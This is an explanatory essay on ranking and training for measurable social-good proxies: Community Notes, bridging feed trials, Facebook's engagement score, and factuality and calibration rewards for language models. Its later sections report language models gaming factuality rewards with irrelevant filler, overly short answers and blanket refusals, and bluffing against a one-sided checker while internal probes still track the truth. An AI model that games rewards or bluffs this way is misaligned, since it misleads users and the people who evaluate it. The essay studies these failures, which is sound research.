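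AI writers don't seem to succeed just by choosing subjects where agreement is easy. The R Street Institute found that they mostly leave cryptocurrency scams to humans and that their notes succeed more often than human notes in every main category. Li and Bakker found that AI notes had an advantage even when the same people rated AI and human notes on the same post, so wording and sources matter too. But within each subject, the Community Writer still looks for posts where it expects agreement, and X raises the quota of writers who find them.

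X publishes enough data for an independent audit to separate these influences. Fact-checkers would judge random samples of displayed and undisplayed notes on each subject, without knowing who wrote each note or whether it was displayed. If accuracy among displayed notes had held steady since AI programs began writing them, the 86% increase would be a gain in accurate corrections. If accuracy had fallen while approval stayed high, the programs would have learned to write notes that raters approve of for reasons other than accuracy.

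## Feeds re-ranked for bridging content

Community Notes applies its agreement rule only to corrections. A platform could instead rank every post in a feed by how well it bridges opposing groups, so that posts both sides value rise above hostile ones. X took a small step in this direction in June 2025, when it began asking some Community Notes contributors to rate ordinary posts, hoping to develop an algorithm that finds posts liked by people with different perspectives, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). Social Media Today reported that X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach.

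Many notes never get enough ratings, and a feed has far more posts to rank, most of them new. Researchers have therefore mostly used programs that read each post and predict whether it would bridge.

### Scores from the text alone

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this approach, a trial run during the 2024 American presidential election. Two of the trial's five ranking methods used Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for insults and, more recently, for constructive qualities. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness, and Interest* (2024) explains how such scores are produced. Between three and ten raters read a comment and mark whether it has some attribute, such as curiosity. If six out of ten say it does, its label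 is 0.6. A model trained on thousands of labelled comments can then predict the label for any new text.

The simpler of the two methods, Uprank Bridging, sorts posts and comments by their average score on six attributes: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The other, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracts points for hostile content:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive persuasion − ½ × toxicity

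Divisive persuasion includes fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and toxicity covers insults and threats. In an invented example, an angry personal story scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.4 for divisive persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity, while a polite but duller post scores 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05. The simpler method ranks the angry story first. The other method ranks the polite post first, with a score of 0.35 against 0.2 for the angry story.

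A third method, Diverse Approval, comes closer to the idea behind Community Notes. It uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to estimate how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would each find a post, on a scale from 1 to 5. The lower estimate is the post's score, and a post needs at least 3 to count as bridging. No actual Republicans or Democrats vote, and Stray and colleagues did not systematically check the estimates against real people's opinions.

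Scores based on a comment's text can differ a good deal from observed agreement. Everyone might approve of a flood warning that contains no compassion, curiosity or personal story, while a moving story about an abortion might contain all three and still divide its readers. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) therefore treats Perspective's bridging attributes and diverse approval as two separate ways to rank the same comments.

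The two kinds of score can also be gamed in different ways. Fake accounts that pose as members of both camps can manipulate observed agreement. They can't change the score a classifier gives a text, but the text's author can change it by rewording the text.

### Six months on three platforms

Stray and colleagues recruited 9,386 American adults who installed a browser extension and kept it for at least a week. When a participant opened Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which returned them in a new order or with some posts added or removed. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the five methods or to a control group that saw the platform's own ranking.

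The two Perspective methods only reordered posts already in the feed. Diverse Approval replaced posts about political or social issues with ones that GPT-4o-mini had rated as bridging. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the posts, often with content that defied expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. Add News inserted up to 15% of a user's daily posts from 95 outlets that the rating organisations NewsGuard and Ad Fontes considered reliable.

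The main outcome was affective polarization, the difference between how people feel about their own party and about the other one. Across all five methods, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group (p < 0.05). That would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the gap between feelings toward the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues equate this with two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization, a comparison that makes the change seem large mainly because the yearly rise is only about 0.6 points.

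The evidence for this small effect is fairly thin. The 1.5-point change is significant only at the 10% level. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X before the trial, the estimated fall in polarization shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant, although this also removed almost half the data. Participants also seem to have become cooler toward their own party by about as much as they became warmer toward the other. Both changes lower the polarization score, though most people would hope only for the second.

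Social trust rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Participants were asked whether most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful", so O'Neill's objection that trust depends on what people are being trusted to do applies here. The rise is consistent with participants' improved view of the other party, but it can't show whether they became better at telling whom to trust.

The trial found no clear evidence that participants became better informed. In each survey, they saw five recent political headlines, some altered to be false, and said which they thought were true. No method had a significant effect on their answers, including Add News, which was meant to increase knowledge.

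Ranking posts for agreement does not necessarily make beliefs more accurate. Jason Burton and colleagues compared ranking for agreement with ranking for accuracy in an experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. They had 500 liberals and conservatives vote on 72 short posts, then used the votes to build three-post feeds for 1,000 other people. Feeds of posts approved by both camps increased consensus on some topics. Feeds of posts chosen to improve group accuracy made factual judgements more accurate. Feeds of posts that a participant's own side liked produced the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, and participants rated those feeds as more insightful.

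### The five methods apart

The table gives each method's effect compared with the control group. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day on a computer. Results in bold are significant at the 5% level.

| | Polarization | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
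| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Only two methods reduced polarization significantly on their own. One of them, Add News, relied on experts' ratings of the outlets and did not score posts for bridging. The other combined bridging scores with penalties for hostility, and its effect was not significant without the penalties.

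Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.046 to a rise of 0.024, so it could have worked as well as Add News or not at all. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that the trial was too small to tell the methods apart. A bug also kept Diverse Approval from working on twitter.com for its first two weeks. It started a month after the Perspective methods, but so did Add News. If Diverse Approval did fail, the trial can't show whether cross-partisan approval is the wrong thing to promote or GPT-4o-mini is bad at predicting it.

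Participants in the five groups reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms than the control group, by 0.038 standard deviations overall. The questions covered things like meaningful connections, useful information and content that was bad for the world. This result is statistically stronger than the fall in polarization. Most of the difference came from Challenging Stereotypes and Add News, which both added posts to users' feeds from accounts they did not follow.

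In the paper's headline figures, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These figures almost match those for the two Perspective methods combined, so the other three methods seem to have had little influence. A simple average of the five methods gives a smaller rise on X, about 0.13 minutes, because Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute. That is a large drop, since participants used X on a computer for only about three minutes a day. Stray and colleagues conclude that bridging need not conflict with a platform's business. On X, that holds for some of their methods but not for Diverse Approval, the one built on cross-partisan approval.

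### Removing hostile posts

A shorter experiment found a somewhat larger effect by concentrating on hostile content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) also used a browser extension, but only on X and only for ten days. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

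The 1,256 participants who completed the study were in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and inserted more of them in the other. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts afterwards felt 2.11 points warmer toward the opposing party on the 100-point scale. Those who saw about 11 more a day felt 2.48 points colder. Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts.

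These figures aren't directly comparable with the 1.5 points in the longer trial, because Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings about the other party, while Stray and colleagues measured the gap between feelings about the two parties. Piccardi and colleagues also selected Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained a lot of politics, and surveyed them the day after the experiment ended, so they couldn't tell whether the effect would last. Still, both experiments suggest that what a feed leaves out matters at least as much as what it promotes. The increase in hostility is also evidence that the posts themselves affect people's feelings.

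### Before anyone adapts

In both experiments, creators had no reason to change what they wrote, because the extensions altered the feeds of only a few thousand people, too few for any politician or newspaper to notice a difference in reach. The results therefore show how well these scores work before anyone tries to game them.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone. The ranking would then cover phones, where people do most of their browsing, and as users became less polarized, they would share less polarizing posts. Creators, including journalists and politicians, might also become more constructive once constructive posts reached more people.

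But creators could instead learn to imitate the cues that the classifier rewards. Suppose a politician's post falsely accuses the other party of planning to cut pensions. It scores 0.2 for bridging, 0.6 for divisive persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity, for a total of −0.3. The politician rewrites it to begin with a story about a worried grandmother, thank readers who disagree and end with a question. The scores might now be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, for a total of about 0.43. The accusation is still false, and none of Perspective's attributes measures whether a post is true.

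Stray and colleagues found a cue of this kind in the trial itself. They had planned to include a seventh bridging attribute, nuance, but dropped it because the classifier was mostly responding to comment length. On test data, that classifier had ranked a nuanced comment above one without nuance 88% of the time. The classifiers for reasoning and curiosity, which the researchers kept, scored 87%. So a classifier can test well while relying on something a writer can easily fake, and a language model could produce many drafts of a post and pick the highest-scoring one.

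If insults are what make people dislike the other party, politer attacks may do less damage, even when the politeness is insincere. A score for tone could therefore keep reducing hostility after creators learn to fake politeness, but it would no longer be a useful sign of good faith or honest argument.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Creators did adapt when Facebook changed its ranking for a social purpose in 2018. That January, the month Facebook announced its trust survey, Zuckerberg said the company's product teams would shift their focus from relevant content to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe what followed.

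Facebook used a point system to measure meaningful interaction. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how closely people were connected. The formula rewarded a friend's comment asking after a sick dog, which might well be a meaningful interaction, but it also rewarded long comments from strangers arguing about race.

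Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn. One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts, a list of things that almost all white people are "guilty of saying", had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with one another. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost traffic, which gave it a reason to blame the change, but Facebook's own researchers heard similar complaints from political parties. In April 2019 they reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, and that the team explicitly attributed this to the new ranking. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

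The Polish figure is a party's own estimate, and parties may like to blame an algorithm for their conduct. But some outside evidence is consistent with it. An analysis for *The Washington Post*, described by Stars and Stripes (2021), found that negative posts by major Polish parties became more likely to get many shares after 2018. Before then, a mix of positive and negative posts had done well. Facebook replied in an internal memo that American polarization began rising decades before social media and had fallen in some countries where social media use is high. This is a good argument against blaming Facebook for polarization as a whole, but it doesn't show that parties kept posting as before.

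Facebook had evidence that its score for meaningful social interactions (MSI) was diverging from its goal, yet it later protected the score from changes meant to serve that goal. The change slowed the decline in comments, as intended, but surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. In spring 2020 the company stopped favouring posts about politics and health for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares, after tests showed that this reduced false content. When staff proposed extending the fix, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but according to a memo about the meeting, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

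Producers can also respond to a ranking change by improving what they post. Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, studied German newspapers after Facebook changed its ranking in December 2013 and August 2014 to favour high-quality news. The political viewpoints in each newspaper's Facebook posts became less concentrated, by about half a standard deviation on the researchers' measures. Newspapers can make this change easily because they already have reporting on many subjects from many points of view. A party that wants to attack its opponents has no such stock, and rewording the attack is easier than giving it up.

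A ranking that penalizes outrage would probably not repeat Facebook's mistake, since it scores the text of a post instead of counting its comments. The more likely problem seems to be that creators would merely imitate politeness. Members of Stray's team are now building open-source feeds for the social network Bluesky, so creators could study the ranking. If enough people use those feeds to affect a creator's reach, researchers could compare posts from before and after the launch to see how creators adapt.

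## Accuracy scores as targets for crowds and language models

An accuracy score compares a post with the facts, unlike a civility classifier or a helpfulness score, on which a false post can do well. Accuracy scores should therefore be harder to game, since rewording a false claim politely doesn't make it true. The evidence so far suggests that accuracy checks catch most false claims, but people and programs can still raise their scores by adding irrelevant facts, saying very little or guessing. A high score also doesn't show that a speaker is sincere, because a speaker can be right by luck.

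### Crowds that rate single claims

Pennycook and Rand, who had tested trust ratings of whole news sites, later helped test whether laypeople can judge individual articles. Judging individual articles matters because good outlets sometimes publish errors and readers tend to distrust outlets they haven't heard of. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), Facebook supplied 207 articles that its algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Each of 1,128 Americans read the headline and opening of 20 articles and rated them on seven scales related to accuracy. Half also saw the publisher's web address. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article.

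The fact-checkers often disagreed. The average correlation between their ratings was 0.62, and all three gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles. For a group of eight laypeople, balanced by party and shown the publisher, the average rating had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66.

Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd agrees with fact-checkers about as well as fact-checkers agree with one another. The comparison somewhat favors the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than one. If every pair of fact-checkers correlates at 0.62, a fourth fact-checker would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three. So 22 laypeople who read only a headline and an opening come close to matching one professional who did the research.

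Given one article that most fact-checkers called true and one that they didn't, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% to 78% for the rest.

Allen and colleagues suggest inviting raters at random, as Facebook did for its trust survey. That guards against organised campaigns, but publishers could still game the ratings. The study's participants didn't look anything up, so they were judging whether a headline sounded true. If such ratings determined an article's reach, a publisher could learn to write false headlines that sound ordinary, and a crowd that reads only headlines would have little chance of catching them.

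Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, tested what happens when users receive such judgements as a reward. They added "trust" and "distrust" buttons to the usual "like" and "dislike". Each press applies to a single post, so the buttons work more like accuracy ratings than like trust ratings of whole outlets.

In the first of six experiments, 106 Democrats and Republicans reacted to 100 posts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half of them true. Discernment for the "trust" button was the share of true posts that a participant trusted minus the share of false posts they trusted. For the "distrust" button, it was the share of false posts they distrusted minus the share of true ones. Discernment averaged 0.127 for the trust and distrust buttons and 0.047 for the like and dislike buttons. A single press of a trust or distrust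 button is therefore weak evidence about whether a post is true, but many presses together provide stronger evidence.

Another 288 people then chose which of the same posts to share. Some saw how many people trusted or distrusted each post they shared, some saw likes or dislikes, and some saw nothing:

| Feedback on shared posts | Share of true posts shared minus share of false posts shared |
|---|---|
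| Trusts or distrusts | 0.18 |
| Likes or dislikes | 0.085 |
| None | 0.084 |

Since people shared about a third of the posts overall, these figures imply that the trust and distrust groups shared roughly 40% of true posts and 22% of false ones, while the like and dislike groups shared about 38% of true posts and 30% of false ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from sharing fewer falsehoods. The gap in discernment between Democrats and Republicans also shrank from 0.23 to 0.08.

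The sharers believed that other users were reacting live, but they saw counts recorded in the first experiment. The people who had pressed the buttons had no reason to punish opponents, and the sharers could only choose among existing posts and couldn't write new ones to win trust. The experiment shows that people respond to this reward before anyone has learned to game it, but it doesn't show that the sharers became more sincere. Someone who shares a true post to collect trusts may not care whether it is true, though the people who read it are still better off.

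### Checking an answer claim by claim

Developers can't recruit 26 people to judge every answer a model writes in training, so they use other programs. A typical factuality reward works like this:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims that someone could check. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three: her birthplace, her year of birth and the prizes.
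2. A search engine looks for evidence on each claim.
3. A language model reads the results and labels each claim supported or unsupported.
4. The answer's precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut the time for this check from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, which made it fast enough to use as a reward during training. They report that a model rewarded only for factuality can cheat by writing much shorter answers, since it is much easier to state one correct fact than fifty. If the reward also pays for detail, the model can fill its answers with irrelevant facts. Their full reward therefore has three parts:

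reward = supported claims/(all claims + 1) + *λ* × log(1 + supported claims) + *μ* × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The weights *λ* and *μ* set how heavily detail and relevance count. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with different combinations of these weights and tested it on six sets of questions. The win rate is how often another model, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

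| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but the judge usually preferred the original answers. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the facts had become less relevant. Rewarding detail as well improved both factual measures, but the judge chose the new answers even less often. The researchers found that the model was adding general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an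 immigration attorney and that it had few details about him, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

In these tests, rewarding precision alone shortened the answers only a little. The average number of claims fell from about 46 to 40, because the model dropped more than half of its unsupported claims but added supported ones. The formula adds 1 to the number of claims to avoid dividing by zero. This may have kept the answers from shrinking further, because one correct claim out of one scores 0.5, while fifty out of fifty score 0.98.

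Adding relevance to the reward fixed the problem and lowered precision by less than two points. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the added term rewards answers that one language model prefers, the win rate measures how often another language model prefers them, and no human compared the answers. The fix also puts a measure of approval back into the reward, which brings some risk of sycophancy.

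### True but beside the point

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (October 2026) tried to reproduce five methods of this kind, including Chen and colleagues'. They did not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five. When they applied the methods to the same small Llama model, none substantially improved on the untrained version. Their rerun of Chen and colleagues' method used a tenth of the original training and adjusted only a small add-on to the model, so it does not fully refute the original work.

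The study is more informative about what the rewards encourage. Amatya and colleagues had a language model mark claims that were true but didn't address the question. For every method that gave long answers, about two fifths of the biographies contained such filler. Excluding it lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general questions.

The untrained model lost about 7 and 13 points in the same way, so training hadn't created the habit, but the rewards didn't discourage it. Chen and colleagues' reward even rose with the number of filler claims, because the relevance term was too small to offset their effect.

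The other rewards missed different problems. The FAITH method, which trained on short questions and gave credit for brief answers, achieved the highest precision on biographies by shrinking them to about one word, with an average of 0.4 supported claims each. The KnowRL method produced longer biographies than the original model, but a smaller share of their claims were correct. Chen and colleagues' reward scored their own method's answers higher than those of the other methods only because the others failed a format check.

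Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand to test the checker. On the claims where they agreed, the checker was right about 97% of those it accepted, but only 65% of those it rejected. False claims rarely got past it, but it rejected many true ones, presumably because the search hadn't found evidence for them. In this respect, accuracy resisted optimization better than trust or agreement. The models mostly exploited the reward with true statements, although with longer training they might have found more ways to fool the checker.

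Developers can also reward a model for covering the right points rather than for avoiding errors. They write a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, then reward the model according to the weighted share its answer covers. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained a model on medical questions this way. Its answers became more complete but also longer, with more errors and unnecessary material. GPT-5.4 chose them over those the model gave before this training in only 10.6% of comparisons.

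Ryu and colleagues then added their own version of precision, in which a sentence counts only if it is correct and necessary. Each point in the rubric is worth one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that make it, so three sentences that make the same point get a third each. They combined precision and coverage with a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. An answer with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18.

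With this reward, the model covered about as much of the rubric in far fewer words, and its win rate rose to 68.0%. This is good evidence that filler comes from particular rewards and not from accuracy scores in general. But this reward depends on someone knowing beforehand what a good answer should contain.

### Saying less

The opposite way to raise an accuracy score is to make fewer claims. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer a factual score of 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise. This rule strongly favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 14 claims has a 49% chance of containing no errors, while an answer with six claims has a 74% chance.

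One of their models answered questions about documents it was given. After training, the share of its answers without an error rose from 35% to 82%. The number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2, and the share of claims that were correct rose from 85% to 95%, so the average answer went from about 12 true claims and two false ones to about six true claims and 0.3 false ones. Someone who needs a complete account of the document might prefer the model as it was before training.

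The reward already included a penalty for thin answers, but it was at most 0.2 points, compared with a full point for avoiding errors. When the researchers tied the penalty to the number of claims instead, answers grew longer late in training and accuracy fell to the lowest level of any version they tried. Rewarding whichever of two answers a judge found more informative didn't make answers longer, perhaps because the original model's longer answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the short ones.

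The models learned to refuse questions before they learned to answer more of them correctly. On trivia questions, the rate of wrong answers dropped sharply in the first 40 steps of training, and accuracy rose noticeably only after that. One trained model refused about 30% of the questions in a hard biographical set.

"I don't know" is a truthful answer from a speaker who doesn't know, though not a useful one. But Wang and colleagues also trained a model on prompts of which only half included an instruction to admit ignorance. When they tested it without the instruction, it didn't identify a single unanswerable question. It had learned to say "I don't know" when instructed to, but had not learned a general habit of avoiding overclaiming.

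### Guessing and bluffing

Most tests of language models give no credit for admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers simply right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". The tenth uses a ten-point scale, but may still score "I don't know" below an answer with invented facts.

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, and abstaining scores 0. A model that always guesses therefore outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains when it would have to guess. Suppose both can answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and would guess right on a fifth of the rest. The model that abstains scores 60, while the one that guesses scores 68 but also gives 32 wrong answers that its users may believe.

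The guesser's eight extra correct answers are accurate but not sincere. Each conveys much more confidence than the model's evidence supports, so they are no more truthful than its 32 mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They argue that such errors originate in the first stage of training, even if the training text contains no errors. If a fifth of all birthdays appear only once in the text, they expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit when it doesn't know, but developers who want high benchmark scores have a reason to teach it to guess instead.

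They propose taking points off for wrong answers. With a penalty of three points, the 20% guess earns

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2

so abstaining is better. In general, if a model has a probability *p* of being right and the penalty is *c*, answering pays only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). A penalty of 3 sets this threshold at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in each question, because otherwise a model can't know how cautious to be. They also want it in the main benchmarks, since a separate test of honesty would have little weight against all the tests that reward guessing.

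This works if the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones and the training teaches it to act on the difference. In *Honesty Is a Race* (November 2026), Bottman and Oblomkov studied when training instead teaches a model to bluff.

In one task, a model has to say whether a short computer program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input that makes the program fail, which a checker can confirm. Nobody can confirm the answer "correct" in the same way, because tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. A reward for answering "correct" will therefore also go to wrong answers about programs whose bugs the tests missed. The researchers imitated this by always rewarding the answer "correct".

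On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that earns a certain payment *b*. An honest attempt to show the bug earns *r* if it succeeds, which happens with probability *p*. To a first approximation, training favours honesty when

*p* × *r* > *b*

If the model finds a valid input 70% of the time and earns 1 point for it, honesty averages 0.7 points, so it wins when a bluff earns 0.6 and loses when a bluff earns 0.8. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on logic puzzles, two code models and school mathematics. No model ended up bluffing when honesty earned more on average at the start. In most of the tests where honesty earned much less, honest answers almost disappeared.

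Just below the threshold, the result depended on whether the model could improve in time. The researchers compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. Both gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker rewarded improvement. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine models under the lottery ended up bluffing. Under the checker, five stayed honest or recovered, and two more had not settled either way when training ended.

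A larger reward for the honest answer isn't always safer. When the average reward for trying to show a bug was three times the reward for bluffing, both code models called correct programs buggy more often. The share of correct programs they recognised fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

In the mathematics test, which bears directly on Kalai and colleagues' proposal, the model could solve about 70% of the problems and lost points for wrong answers. It kept answering most of them when the penalty was about 3, but in two separate runs with a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering "I don't know" to nearly everything. It presumably had a better than 90% chance of solving the easier problems, so it was saying it didn't know when it could have answered. A penalty that makes sense for scoring a finished model can therefore be too harsh for training one.

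Bottman and Oblomkov also examined the internal activity of models that had learned to bluff on the logic puzzles. Before training, they had fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to predict whether a puzzle's goal followed from its premises. After training, the models claimed that nearly every goal did. But given one puzzle whose goal followed and one whose goal didn't, the probe still identified which was which at least 92% of the time. Training had changed what the models said more than what they represented, which looks like a loss of sincerity rather than knowledge.

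But the internal signal had also moved. With its original cutoff, the probe now misread between 55% and 98% of the puzzles on which the models were bluffing. It is also unsettled whether such a signal counts as a belief. The experiments used small models, and many of the results rest on a single run.

### Paying for honest confidence

Penalties for wrong answers make a model choose between answering and staying silent. A developer can instead ask the model for an answer and a probability that it is right, then score both. This works only if the scoring rule is proper, meaning that the model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns.

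The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If the true probability of being right is *p*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term on the right depends on *q*, and it reaches its minimum of zero when *q* equals *p*. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens the score.

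Without the squaring, the rule would reward exaggeration. If the penalty were just the distance between confidence and outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right would average a penalty of 0.42 by stating 70% confidence, but only 0.30 by stating 100%.

A model that had to minimise only the Brier score could cheat by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. This earns a perfect score, whereas an honest answer with an 80% chance of being right costs 0.16 on average. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore pay one point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score. The average reward is then

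*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

For any answer, the model gets its highest score, *p*², by setting *q* to *p*. Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.04 if the model reports 20% confidence, and −0.6 if it reports certainty. Guessing is no longer a problem because the model has to report how likely each guess is to be right.

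Not every proper rule can be combined with a point for correctness in this way. The logarithmic score, another common choice, deducts 0.69 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right, even when the model's stated confidence is an honest 50%. This penalty is larger than the half point the answer earns on average for being right, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score higher.

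Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often could not be sure of the answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, from trivia to mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, with answers grouped by confidence.

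| | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier score added | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding the model only for right answers made it more overconfident on unfamiliar questions, as Kalai and colleagues' argument would predict. Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on questions similar to those in training and roughly halved it on others, with little effect on accuracy. Instructing the model to think about its uncertainty, without changing the reward, helped much less.

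A model can have a calibration error as low as 0.03 without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time could reach zero by stating 62% confidence in every answer, but this would not help users decide which answers to believe. Its average Brier score would be about 0.24. The trained model scored better, at 0.21, so it did learn to separate right answers from wrong ones, but not very well. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it had stated more confidence in the right one 69% of the time.

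### When the checker is wrong or missing

A proper scoring rule comes closer than any other accuracy score to rewarding sincerity, because a forecaster expects the best score from reporting the probability they actually believe. But the score depends on the outcome a checker records, so if the checker makes mistakes, the rule rewards a model for predicting the checker's verdict instead of the truth.

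Suppose a model can give a careful answer with a 60% chance of being true, which the checker will reject if it is false. It can also give a persuasive answer with a 30% chance of being true, which the checker will accept 70% of the time even if it is false. The checker will accept the persuasive answer with a probability of

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79

Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the persuasive answer scores 0.79², or about 0.62, and the careful one scores 0.36. Training therefore favours giving the persuasive answer, which is probably false, with a stated confidence of 79%. The model would look perfectly calibrated when measured against the checker's records.

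The checker that Amatya and colleagues audited has the opposite fault. It seldom accepted a false claim, but about a third of the claims it rejected were correct. A model trained on those verdicts to state its confidence would understate it for true but obscure facts, and might leave them out.

Other claims never get an outcome. If nobody ever finds the bug in a program, and the reward counts "correct" as the right answer until someone does, a model will learn to say "correct" with near certainty. Advice about a quarrel or a career may never have an outcome to score. A developer can leave such questions out of training and hope that the model will still state its confidence honestly on them after training on questions with known answers. Damani and colleagues' results on unfamiliar questions are mildly encouraging, but all of those questions also had known answers.

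## Whether AI can be trained on social-good objectives

Some of what people want from an AI system has no answer key. Examples are fair answers about politics, sound advice, and corrections that both sides of a dispute can accept. Developers can still reward a model for something measurable that tends to go with these goods. A pessimistic argument holds that this must fail in the end:

1. A social good can enter training only through a measure.
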